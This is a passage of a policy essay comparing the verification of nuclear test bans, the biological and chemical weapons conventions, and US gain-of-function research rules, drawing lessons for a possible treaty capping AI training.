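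The State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95% of cases. If Washington had treated only estimates above 300 kilotons as proof of a breach, ten tests at the 150-kiloton limit would have had a 22% chance of producing at least one false accusation. A country that secretly tested at 200 kilotons would have had a 13% chance of being caught on each test and a 74% chance of being caught at least once in ten. The Office of Technology Assessment did not regard random error as room for cheating, because the country could not know in advance whether the error would raise or lower the estimate. An error in the bias correction is more serious because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, and more tests would not reveal it.

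### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from the wave's speed.

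CORRTEX required foreign staff and equipment at the site for every test, and it could not detect a test that nobody had declared. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could be just as accurate if the two countries first calibrated each other's sites with a few explosions of known yield. It gave these uncertainties for large tests:

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Likely true yield if the estimate is 150 kilotons |
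|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as the State Department described it | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave, site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 | 94 to 240, at a factor of 1.6 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris | 1.1 | 136 to 165 |

Arguments over Soviet cheating had by then stalled the treaty in the Senate for years, as Michael Krepon recalls in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In August and September 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the yield with their own equipment.

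A protocol in June 1990 gave each country the right to measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, to record them at seismic stations inside the other's territory, and to take rock samples for tests above 35 kilotons. Both then ratified the treaty, which entered into force that December, 16 years after they signed it. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October, so the protocol never applied to a Soviet explosion.

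The two sides had agreed on the 150-kiloton limit from the start, but they spent those years arguing about how to measure yields, even though every test was a large explosion at a known place. The size of a training run is also open to honest dispute, and a run produces no shock wave to reveal that it has taken place.

### Detecting small explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. A 179th country ratified it recently, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it is still not in force because all 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The US Senate refused its consent in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Russian officials blame the United States, saying it does not want to accept international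 limits. The major nuclear powers have observed a voluntary moratorium on testing since the 1990s.

Under a limit of zero, a verifier can establish a breach without calculating a yield, so the dispute over constants becomes irrelevant to compliance. The verifier must instead detect much smaller explosions and show that they were nuclear. A cap on AI training still requires measuring a run's size, because it permits smaller runs.

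Detection is the easier half. The treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of seismic stations, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound sensors and detectors of radioactive particles and gases. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the network could detect explosions well below 1 kiloton anywhere in the world if nobody tried to muffle them. Its threshold in the oceans was 10 tons or less. Some places are monitored more closely. Ringdal (1989) calculated that a single group of seismometers in Norway could detect an unmuffled explosion of 0.1 kilotons at Semipalatinsk.

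Seismologists must then identify the event. They can rule out most earthquakes, which are too deep or in an implausible place for a nuclear test. They can also compare kinds of waves, since an earthquake creates much stronger surface waves than an explosion with a similar local magnitude. For example, the American explosion in the 1988 experiment had a local magnitude of 5.6 and a nearby earthquake had one of 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were ten times larger. The conventional form of this comparison works only above a body-wave magnitude of about 4.0 to 4.5, or roughly 0.25 to 1.2 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, so smaller events require other methods.

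Mining blasts can also be confused with nuclear tests. Khalturin and colleagues report that industry sets off a few hundred chemical blasts above 1 kiloton every year and thousands between 0.1 and 1 kiloton. If these shook the ground as efficiently as a nuclear test, they would overwhelm the monitoring network. But stations detect about a hundredth as many as the formula predicts, largely because mining engineers fire the charges in sequence instead of all at once.

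A country can also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. At low frequencies this can make the signal 70 times weaker, lowering the magnitude by log 70, or 1.85. A one-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would then register as magnitude 2.6 instead of 4.45. Digging a large enough cavity in secret is difficult, and the method gets harder as yields rise. The National Research Council concluded that even with full decoupling, a country in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the chance of detection by open networks under 10%.

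On-site inspections could settle some doubtful cases. Inspectors would probably find evidence of a test above about 0.1 kilotons if they knew where to look and nobody obstructed them. Under the treaty, an inspection needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council, so no single country can veto it, whereas the United States and China each could under MIRI's draft AI treaty. But the right to inspect begins only when the test ban enters into force, so for now the organisation can only practise, as it did in Namibia in November 2026 with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, according to Kommersant.

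### What "zero" covers

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, points out in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that the treaty banning every nuclear explosion does not define an explosion. The ban is therefore less clear than Schelling's "no gas", though it sounds as simple.

American scientists still blow up small amounts of plutonium in tunnels at the Nevada site. They keep these experiments "subcritical", meaning no self-sustaining chain reaction starts, and the United States considers them legal. In a "hydronuclear" test, a chain reaction does start, but it releases less energy than the conventional explosive that sets it off. The National Research Council considers hydronuclear tests banned. Lewis thinks Russia and China may read the treaty as permitting small chain reactions.

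No distant sensor could resolve this. The conventional explosive in a warhead typically weighs less than 100 kilograms, so a hydronuclear test could have a yield more than a thousand times smaller than the 0.1 kilotons that inspectors could probably confirm on site. All three countries also run permitted experiments at their old test sites, so new tunnels or buildings there are weak evidence of a banned test.

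In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the moratorium to a zero-yield standard. Russia rejected the accusation. Neither side could produce evidence that would satisfy the other, and they may have meant different things by compliance.

### The accusation against China

The United States has accused China of a larger explosion. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China used decoupling to hide its tests.

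His colleague Christopher Yeaw gave details 11 days later, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

Outside experts were less sure. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, agreed that the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, and he could not rule out a natural event. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that these data alone could not establish their cause (quoted in National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*). China called the accusation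 "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

The Semipalatinsk formula shows how little a magnitude of 2.75 settles, though seismologists did not design it for Lop Nur or for events this small. If the explosion was not muffled, it gives

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = −2.27, so Y = about 5 tons

If full decoupling lowered the magnitude by 1.85 units, the same calculation gives about 1.6 kilotons, some 300 times more. The yield of hundreds of tons that DiNanno alleged falls well within that range, but so does an ordinary blast of a few tons of chemical explosive.

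In the 1980s both governments accepted that the explosions were nuclear tests and argued about their size, but in this case they disagree about whether there was a test at all. If American intelligence agencies have better evidence, it may not help much in public. The National Research Council noted that American monitoring is better than the international network's but mostly classified, which limits its use in diplomacy. The treaty organisation supplies data to its members and leaves them to decide what caused an event.

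On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The explosion imitated a decoupled test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). The National Research Council had recommended research on decoupling 14 years earlier.

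### A low threshold compared with a ban

Experts in the 1980s disagreed about whether a complete test ban was verifiable. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor such a ban even against extreme efforts at evasion. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could rule out very small tests.

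The Office of Technology Assessment set out what monitoring could achieve at each level:

| Limit | What a verifier would need | Assessment in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | Mainly stations outside the Soviet Union | High confidence, no credible way to evade detection |
| Between 1 or 2 and 10 kilotons | Stations inside the country, rules for large chemical blasts | Most experts thought about 5 kilotons feasible |
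| Below 1 or 2 kilotons | An extensive internal network | Might detect decoupled tests but not identify them with confidence |
| Zero | The same, with other intelligence | Some tests could always escape, so acceptance is a political choice |

It therefore suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons, building a network good enough for a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons, and lowering the limit as experience accumulated. The plan would have let the two countries learn what they could verify before relying on it. But it would also have required them to measure yields near each new limit, and yield estimates are less reliable below 10 kilotons because small explosions transmit their energy to the rock less consistently.

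A ban avoids that difficulty. A verifier that identifies a five-kiloton nuclear explosion has found a breach of a ban, but the same test would be legal under a ten-kiloton limit. With the same instruments, a verifier can therefore prove at least as many breaches under a ban as under any threshold. Critics are right that the smallest tests would escape detection under a ban, but they would also escape it under a one-kiloton threshold, which would make most of them legal.

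Whether this matters depends on what a country can gain from a test too small to detect. The National Research Council judged that Russia or China could use such tests to check computer models and modernise existing weapons. They would need several tests of multiple kilotons to deploy a new type of strategic weapon outside their past experience, and a complete monitoring network and American intelligence would probably detect those tests even if they were muffled. A country with no testing experience could build a simple fission bomb without any test, so no test ban would stop it.

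The test ban can therefore tolerate some undetected cheating, because the most valuable violations are also the easiest to detect. This relationship has been fairly stable, although better computer models may let designers learn more from a small experiment than they once could. In AI, the amount of undetected cheating that can be tolerated shrinks much faster as training methods improve.

Detection has not guaranteed compliance either. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. North Korea had never signed the treaty, and it tested five more times by 2017 despite UN sanctions. No country is known to have conducted a full-scale test since, the longest such period since 1945. The pause may not last. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Floyd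 told Kommersant in November 2026 that he was worried about governments willing to consider a return to testing.

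## The biological and chemical weapons bans

The nuclear test treaty bans every nuclear explosion, so nobody enforcing it has to ask what an explosion was for. Anyone enforcing a ban on biological or chemical weapons has to consider purpose, because hospitals, vaccine makers and chemical plants use many of the same germs and chemicals that an army might. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both ban the weapons completely and exempt peaceful work, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

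### The purpose test

Members of the biological convention promise in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease.) The article names no germs and sets no quantities. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. A second clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The convention leaves the safety of civilian pathogen research to national rules.

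An inspector could observe types and quantities, but deciding whether they are justified takes judgement. The treaty's comprehensive ban on weapons therefore depends on a standard that has to be interpreted. The wording has stayed useful because it covers any organism that anyone discovers or designs. The chairman of the current talks has mentioned reports of AI systems designing viruses not found in nature, and Article I covers such viruses without amendment.

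The wording is harder to apply to defence research. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, filled with harmless material, to learn how well the original worked. American officials called this defensive. Critics replied that the second clause bans such weapons and contains no exemption for studying them, and there was no court or inspectorate that could decide who was right.

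The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for a meeting of all members or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Russia did both in 2022, making allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. The meeting ended without consensus and the Council rejected Russia's draft resolution, according to BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022), which reports from the convention's meetings. It adds that experts on peaceful research saw nothing suspicious in the published evidence.

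### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union broke the ban almost from the start. It was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official text, yet it was already expanding its weapons programme when the treaty came into force in 1975. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

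In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The US government asked for an explanation the next year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some prominent American scientists found this plausible, and nobody could determine the cause without access to the city.

The programme came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. American and British officials confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private and obtained visits in January 1991 to four sites, where their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. American scientists then went to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

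By then the treaty had been in force for 17 years, and its procedures had contributed almost nothing to exposing the Soviet program. A complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto. The case also weakens the argument that a secret AI project would leak because too many people would know about it. Biopreparat had far more staff than a training run needs, yet it lasted about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. However, the Soviet police state made leaking unusually dangerous.

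UN inspectors did better in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, using Security Council powers that went far beyond those in the convention. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to feed bacterial cultures, in a single year, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The test of "types and quantities" can therefore work if inspectors can check the quantities.

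### The failed protocol

Members spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to the biological convention. A paper from the 1994 BWC Special Conference records general support for a legally binding instrument, with declarations, visits, inspections and investigations as important elements. Negotiators then worked until 2001 on a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine plants, and a new organisation would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspected breaches.

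The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Donald Mahley, its chief negotiator, said the protocol would not help anyone verify compliance, because so many ordinary sites could be misused and a violator could easily hide. He also said that visits would endanger biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed. Most American allies had been willing to accept the draft, but several other governments disliked parts of it, so it might have failed anyway.

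Mahley's first two objections were that the inspections were too weak and too intrusive. Both can be true if a visit reveals a lot about legitimate work and little about forbidden work. Mark Daley worries about the same combination in data centres. The American position was still hard to defend against the alternative of no inspections, because even weak visits would have forced a violator to keep its work out of declared sites or disguise it there.

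### The talks since 2022

In 2022, the members agreed to discuss verification again and created a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate allows for "possible legally-binding measures", as quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group covers seven topics, including scientific advice and help for poorer members, and decides by consensus. It had hoped to finish in December 2025 but ended its session that month without a final report, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

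Even if adopted, the draft would not set up inspections. It proposes a further working group to discuss verification. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2026) reports that delegates spent part of a session in August 2026 arguing over whether that group could consider "legally binding arrangements", a phrase the United States questioned. On the last day, more than half a century after the convention was signed, they agreed on topics for the group. An unofficial United Nations transcript shows that the Dutch facilitator copied the structure of Article I for these topics, with one item on prohibited activities, one on agents and their quantities, and one on equipment.

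By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because no part is binding until everyone accepts the whole. Iran and Russia had objected in several sessions, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as deeply contested. The final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided when members created the group, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

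For now, members rely on voluntary reports about their laboratories and vaccine plants, and nobody checks these reports. By December 2025, 117 of the 189 members (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*), or 62%, had submitted reports for that year, a record for the sixth year in a row (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2025).

### Chemical thresholds inside a complete ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, enforced by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), uses almost the same purpose test. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines toxic chemicals as weapons unless a member intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

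The law-enforcement exemption has caused the most trouble. The treaty lets police use tear gas on a crowd but bans its use as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating drug into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and about 130 hostages died. Russia treated this as law enforcement. Members did not decide until 2021 that the exemption excludes spraying such drugs, and Russia opposed the decision.

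Unlike the biological treaty, the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas from the First World War that now goes into plastics. India's National Authority for the CWC describes a fourth category for plants that make other organic chemicals. The amount that a plant handles in a year determines whether its government must declare it and whether inspectors may visit routinely:

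| Category | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All but very small research quantities | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, most chemicals | Above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |

Quantities below these thresholds are still banned if they are meant for weapons. A plant that makes 20 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical for plastics need not be declared, but making the same amount for shells breaches the ban. Under a cap on training compute, by contrast, a run below the cap is legal whatever its developer plans to do with the model.

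Schedule 1 also sets a fixed quantity limit. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total, according to WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, and may transfer them only to other members. Even below that limit, it may hold only amounts justified by research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. An inspector who found 2 tonnes would have proof of a breach without asking what the chemicals were for.

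Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites subject to inspection each year, or about 5%. Most plants were therefore unlikely to be inspected in a given year, though inspectors go more often to those with riskier chemicals. They can also compare one country's declared exports with another's imports. The thresholds suit the quantities that armies have used. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013, and a plant making just under 30 tonnes a year would need more than 40 years to make that much.

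The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines a toxic chemical as any substance that can kill or harm through its effect on living processes, so the ban still applies when its lists of chemicals, called schedules, go out of date. The schedules exist only to direct inspections. According to *Annexure on Chemicals*, from India's National Authority for the CWC, members can add a chemical to Schedule 1 if, for example, its structure and likely properties resemble those of one already listed. In an AI treaty built the same way, inspectors would use a compute threshold to choose which training runs to examine, and the prohibition would cover dangerous systems of any size. Such a treaty would need to define a dangerous system, which has proved difficult in the drafts discussed earlier.

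### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover declared sites, so a careful violator would work elsewhere. To address this, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections. Any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The inspected member may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then negotiate over which areas they see, cover sensitive equipment and limit them to rooms they pick at random, but it must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival.

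On paper, the chemical convention provides a stronger right to inspection than the nuclear test ban or MIRI's draft AI treaty. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. Under the other two treaties, the council has to approve an inspection before it can start.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, although the treaty has been in force since 1997 and American governments have publicly accused Russia, Iran and others of violations. A government that requests an inspection has to reveal some of what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host cleaned up the site in the 108 hours it may take to grant access, the accused country can claim that this proves its innocence. The accuser may also face an inspection request in return. Members sometimes ask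 for clarification privately instead.

The right may still deter some cheating, since nobody can be sure that it will never be used. But the threat becomes less credible with each year that it goes unused, and officials lose the chance to learn how an inspection would go. Governments used other procedures for Syria and the poisonings described below, though these were fairly clear cases, which weakens the usual defence that they are saving this procedure for a clear case.

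### Results of the chemical ban

The convention's main success is the destruction of the declared stockpiles. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The treaty allowed ten years for this, but Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. The delay mattered less because inspectors had counted the weapons and could monitor them until they were destroyed.

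Verifying a declared stockpile does not show that the declaration was complete. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Soviet-era Novichok nerve agent. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain then asked the OPCW for technical assistance, which did not require a challenge inspection, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identity of the poison. The OPCW relies on outside laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains.

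Poisoning somebody with a Novichok was already illegal under the purpose test, but the schedules did not list the group until members added it to Schedule 1 with effect from 7 June 2020. Ten weeks later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent. Listing a chemical helps inspectors monitor factories, but an assassination takes too little of it for any industrial threshold to reveal.

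The convention failed to prevent much wider use in Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Within a year, foreign ships had removed the declared stockpile. But investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine repeatedly. Chlorine is used to purify drinking water and is not on any of the convention's schedules, so inspectors had no reason to count it.

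The OPCW found and judged these breaches fairly well, but the response was weak. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the OPCW's joint investigation with the UN. Members then gave the OPCW its own team to identify attackers, over Russian objections, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in. The OPCW said it wanted to examine more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Assad had declared.

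Libya's new government had similarly declared hidden chemical weapons after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, and Yeltsin's admission also followed a change of regime. In all three countries, the full facts emerged when people with no reason to protect the old programme took power.

### Why only one ban has inspectors

Both treaties are comprehensive bans with an exemption based on purpose, so the choice between a ban and a permissive regime can't explain their different records. People who study them usually cite thresholds, the visibility of production, industry or politics instead.

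Thresholds made chemical inspections manageable by giving the OPCW a list of about 5,000 sites instead of the enormous number of businesses that handle some toxic chemical. Quantities are less informative in biology, because a state can keep a small sample until it wants a weapon and then grow it a thousandfold in ten doublings. Inspectors can count AI chips much as they count tonnes of chemicals, but a finished model is more like a culture because it can be copied. Thresholds may not explain why chemical inspections went ahead and biological ones did not, since the draft biological protocol also had criteria for which sites to declare and still failed. Routine industrial inspections have also not publicly exposed a secret chemical weapons programme. The chemical ban's largest success, the destruction of stockpiles, came from governments declaring what they had.

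Chemical weapons are also easier to see than biological ones. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000, and a stock of that size needs large plants, depots and special shells. A biological programme needs much less material, and its fermenters look like those of a vaccine maker. Satellites could photograph the buildings of the large Soviet biological programme but not show what people were doing inside them. Visibility helps most when an object has no innocent explanation, as with nerve-gas shells, but a data centre usually has one.

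Industry was also more willing to accept chemical inspections than biological ones. Chemical companies advised the negotiators and allowed trial inspections at their plants. The chemical convention also restricts trade with countries outside it, and American companies warned the Senate in 1997 that they could lose up to $600 million of exports a year if the United States did not ratify. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol because a sample or a glimpse of a production process might reveal secrets about a valuable product. They had no comparable sales to lose if the protocol failed. But the American government had its own reasons for rejecting the protocol, especially the secrecy of its biodefence work. Industry opposition also doesn't explain why the 1972 treaty had no inspectors, since the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory long before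 companies had anything to object to.

The remaining explanation is political. The biological convention dates from the Cold War, three years after President Nixon had unilaterally given up American biological weapons, so Washington thought it had little to lose from a ban it couldn't check. Governments finished the chemical convention just after the Cold War, when Moscow had accepted inspections in other treaties and both Moscow and Washington already planned to destroy most of their stocks. By 2001 a new American administration was sceptical of arms control generally. Politics accounts best for the timing, and for why nobody requests challenge inspections. It explains less well why the United States accepted intrusive chemical inspections in 1997 but rejected biological ones four years later. The change of president is part of the answer, but American officials had also doubted the biological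 protocol under President Clinton, mostly for technical reasons.

Politics probably decided whether there would be inspectors at all, while thresholds and industry's support allowed inspectors to do useful work. An AI treaty would have an advantage over the biological convention because only a few companies make advanced chips. But the chemical convention was helped by the United States and Russia having largely stopped wanting the weapons they gave up, whereas the United States and China both still want more capable AI.

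## Funding pauses and case-by-case review for gain-of-function research

National rules govern civilian pathogen research. Since 2014, the United States has had five successive sets of rules for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Scientists do these experiments to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory or that somebody could recreate it from a published paper.

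The United States has used temporary pauses, case-by-case review and a prohibition to limit gain-of-function research. Under all of these rules, someone has to predict what an experiment will produce before it begins. That person has usually been the scientist proposing the experiment or an official at the agency that might fund it.

### The 2014 pause and its exemptions

The dispute began around 2011, when two government-funded teams created mutant forms of H5N1 bird flu. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year from January 2012. In 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal agency, had laboratory accidents with anthrax and a deadly flu virus.

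On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated to confer attributes to influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" that would make them more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the airways. (MERS and SARS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The list of viruses was a bright line, since anyone can check whether a project uses a flu virus, but "reasonably anticipated" was a standard that required a judgement about the project's likely results.

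The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. It asked the scientists in charge to assess whether the pause applied to their projects (U.S. government, 2014), and the funding agency decided unclear cases. Work under contract had to stop, but the government only asked scientists with existing grants to stop. It announced no penalty for continuing and no procedure for finding projects that NIH had missed.

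The head of a funding agency could exempt research from the pause if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause eventually affected 21 projects, ten of which received exemptions, according to figures from NIH's director, Francis Collins, in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Five of the exempted projects concerned flu and five concerned MERS, TheBlaze (2017) reported, citing the New York Times. The government had planned to adopt a new policy in less than a year but took more than three. Collins thought the 11 projects without exemptions were "probably obsolete" by then.

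### Complaints about the pause

Scientists objected within days that the pause had stopped ordinary public health work. KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) describes a meeting of the government's biosecurity advisers that October. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told them that NIH had ordered her to stop projects, including surveillance of circulating flu viruses. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIH, said the pause would end her attempt to develop a laboratory animal for testing MERS drugs, during a MERS outbreak. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, said, "People don't completely understand what is allowed and what is not allowed."

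Schultz-Cherry objected to how officials applied the rule. The pause did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous, and the government confirmed in November that surveillance should continue. Surveillance may have been halted because the definition covered experiments, while NIH funds and stops whole projects. Subbarao's work did fall within the definition, because she wanted a form of the MERS virus that made mice sicker so that she could study the disease in them. She therefore needed an exemption. By mid-December NIH had allowed some MERS researchers to resume, according to KFF's *Scientists To Resume MERS Research Previously Halted By NIH*.

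The record therefore supports the scientists about the first two months, but it is less clear what harm the remaining three years did. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the original bird flu studies, predicted that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reviewed the literature on this kind of research. Its report, *High Risk Research* (2026), concludes that such research has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that there is no broad agreement about what it has directly helped to develop.

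Exemptions weakened the pause but did not make it ineffective, contrary to what critics of the research claim. Officials exempted almost half of the affected projects, and the agency that funded a project also decided whether to exempt it. But the other 11 projects went without exemptions long enough to become outdated. NIH's interpretation of which research the pause covered mattered at least as much as the exemptions, because a project that NIH judged to be outside the pause did not need one.

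*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports that an informal group of NIH scientists advised on which proposals the pause covered. NIH decided that the pause did not cover planned coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Some of the viruses from those experiments later proved more harmful to mice with human genes. NIH has said that these viruses were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have become it, but the results raised doubts about the original prediction of the experiments' effects.

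### Three referrals in five years

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a framework for reviewing proposals one at a time. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" (quoted in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, 2023). A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to be highly transmissible and to cause severe disease.

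The 2017 test dropped the list of three viruses, so it could cover any pathogen, but every part of it now required judgement. A panel at HHS assessed each proposal against eight criteria and gave the funding agency a non-binding recommendation.

Experts immediately saw weaknesses in the criteria. One criterion required that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that a scientist could always satisfy this by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only the dangerous experiment can show with certainty whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between mammals. Lipsitch thought such answers were of little use because every natural strain is different.

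Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, objected to the exemption for surveillance. The exemption addressed the complaint from 2014, but Inglesby argued that a new strain is just as risky when a scientist makes it for surveillance. He would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended.

By January 2023, HHS had reviewed three proposals under the framework, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The pause had affected seven times as many projects, even though it covered only three kinds of virus. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. The pause applied to research that made a virus either more harmful or more transmissible, whereas the framework required a pathogen that was both highly harmful and highly transmissible. Some scientists may also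 have avoided proposals that would need a review.

The low number is therefore weak evidence that anyone evaded the rule. But HHS could not tell whether anyone had, because it saw only the projects that funding agencies referred, and nobody outside those agencies looked at the rest. GAO found that the words "reasonably anticipated" allowed for "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as Becker's Hospital Review quotes it, and that HHS had no assurance that it was reviewing every proposal it should.

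GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" in writing and publish more about who reviews proposals and how, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. Three years later, GAO was still asking HHS to tell the public more about how it assesses risk.

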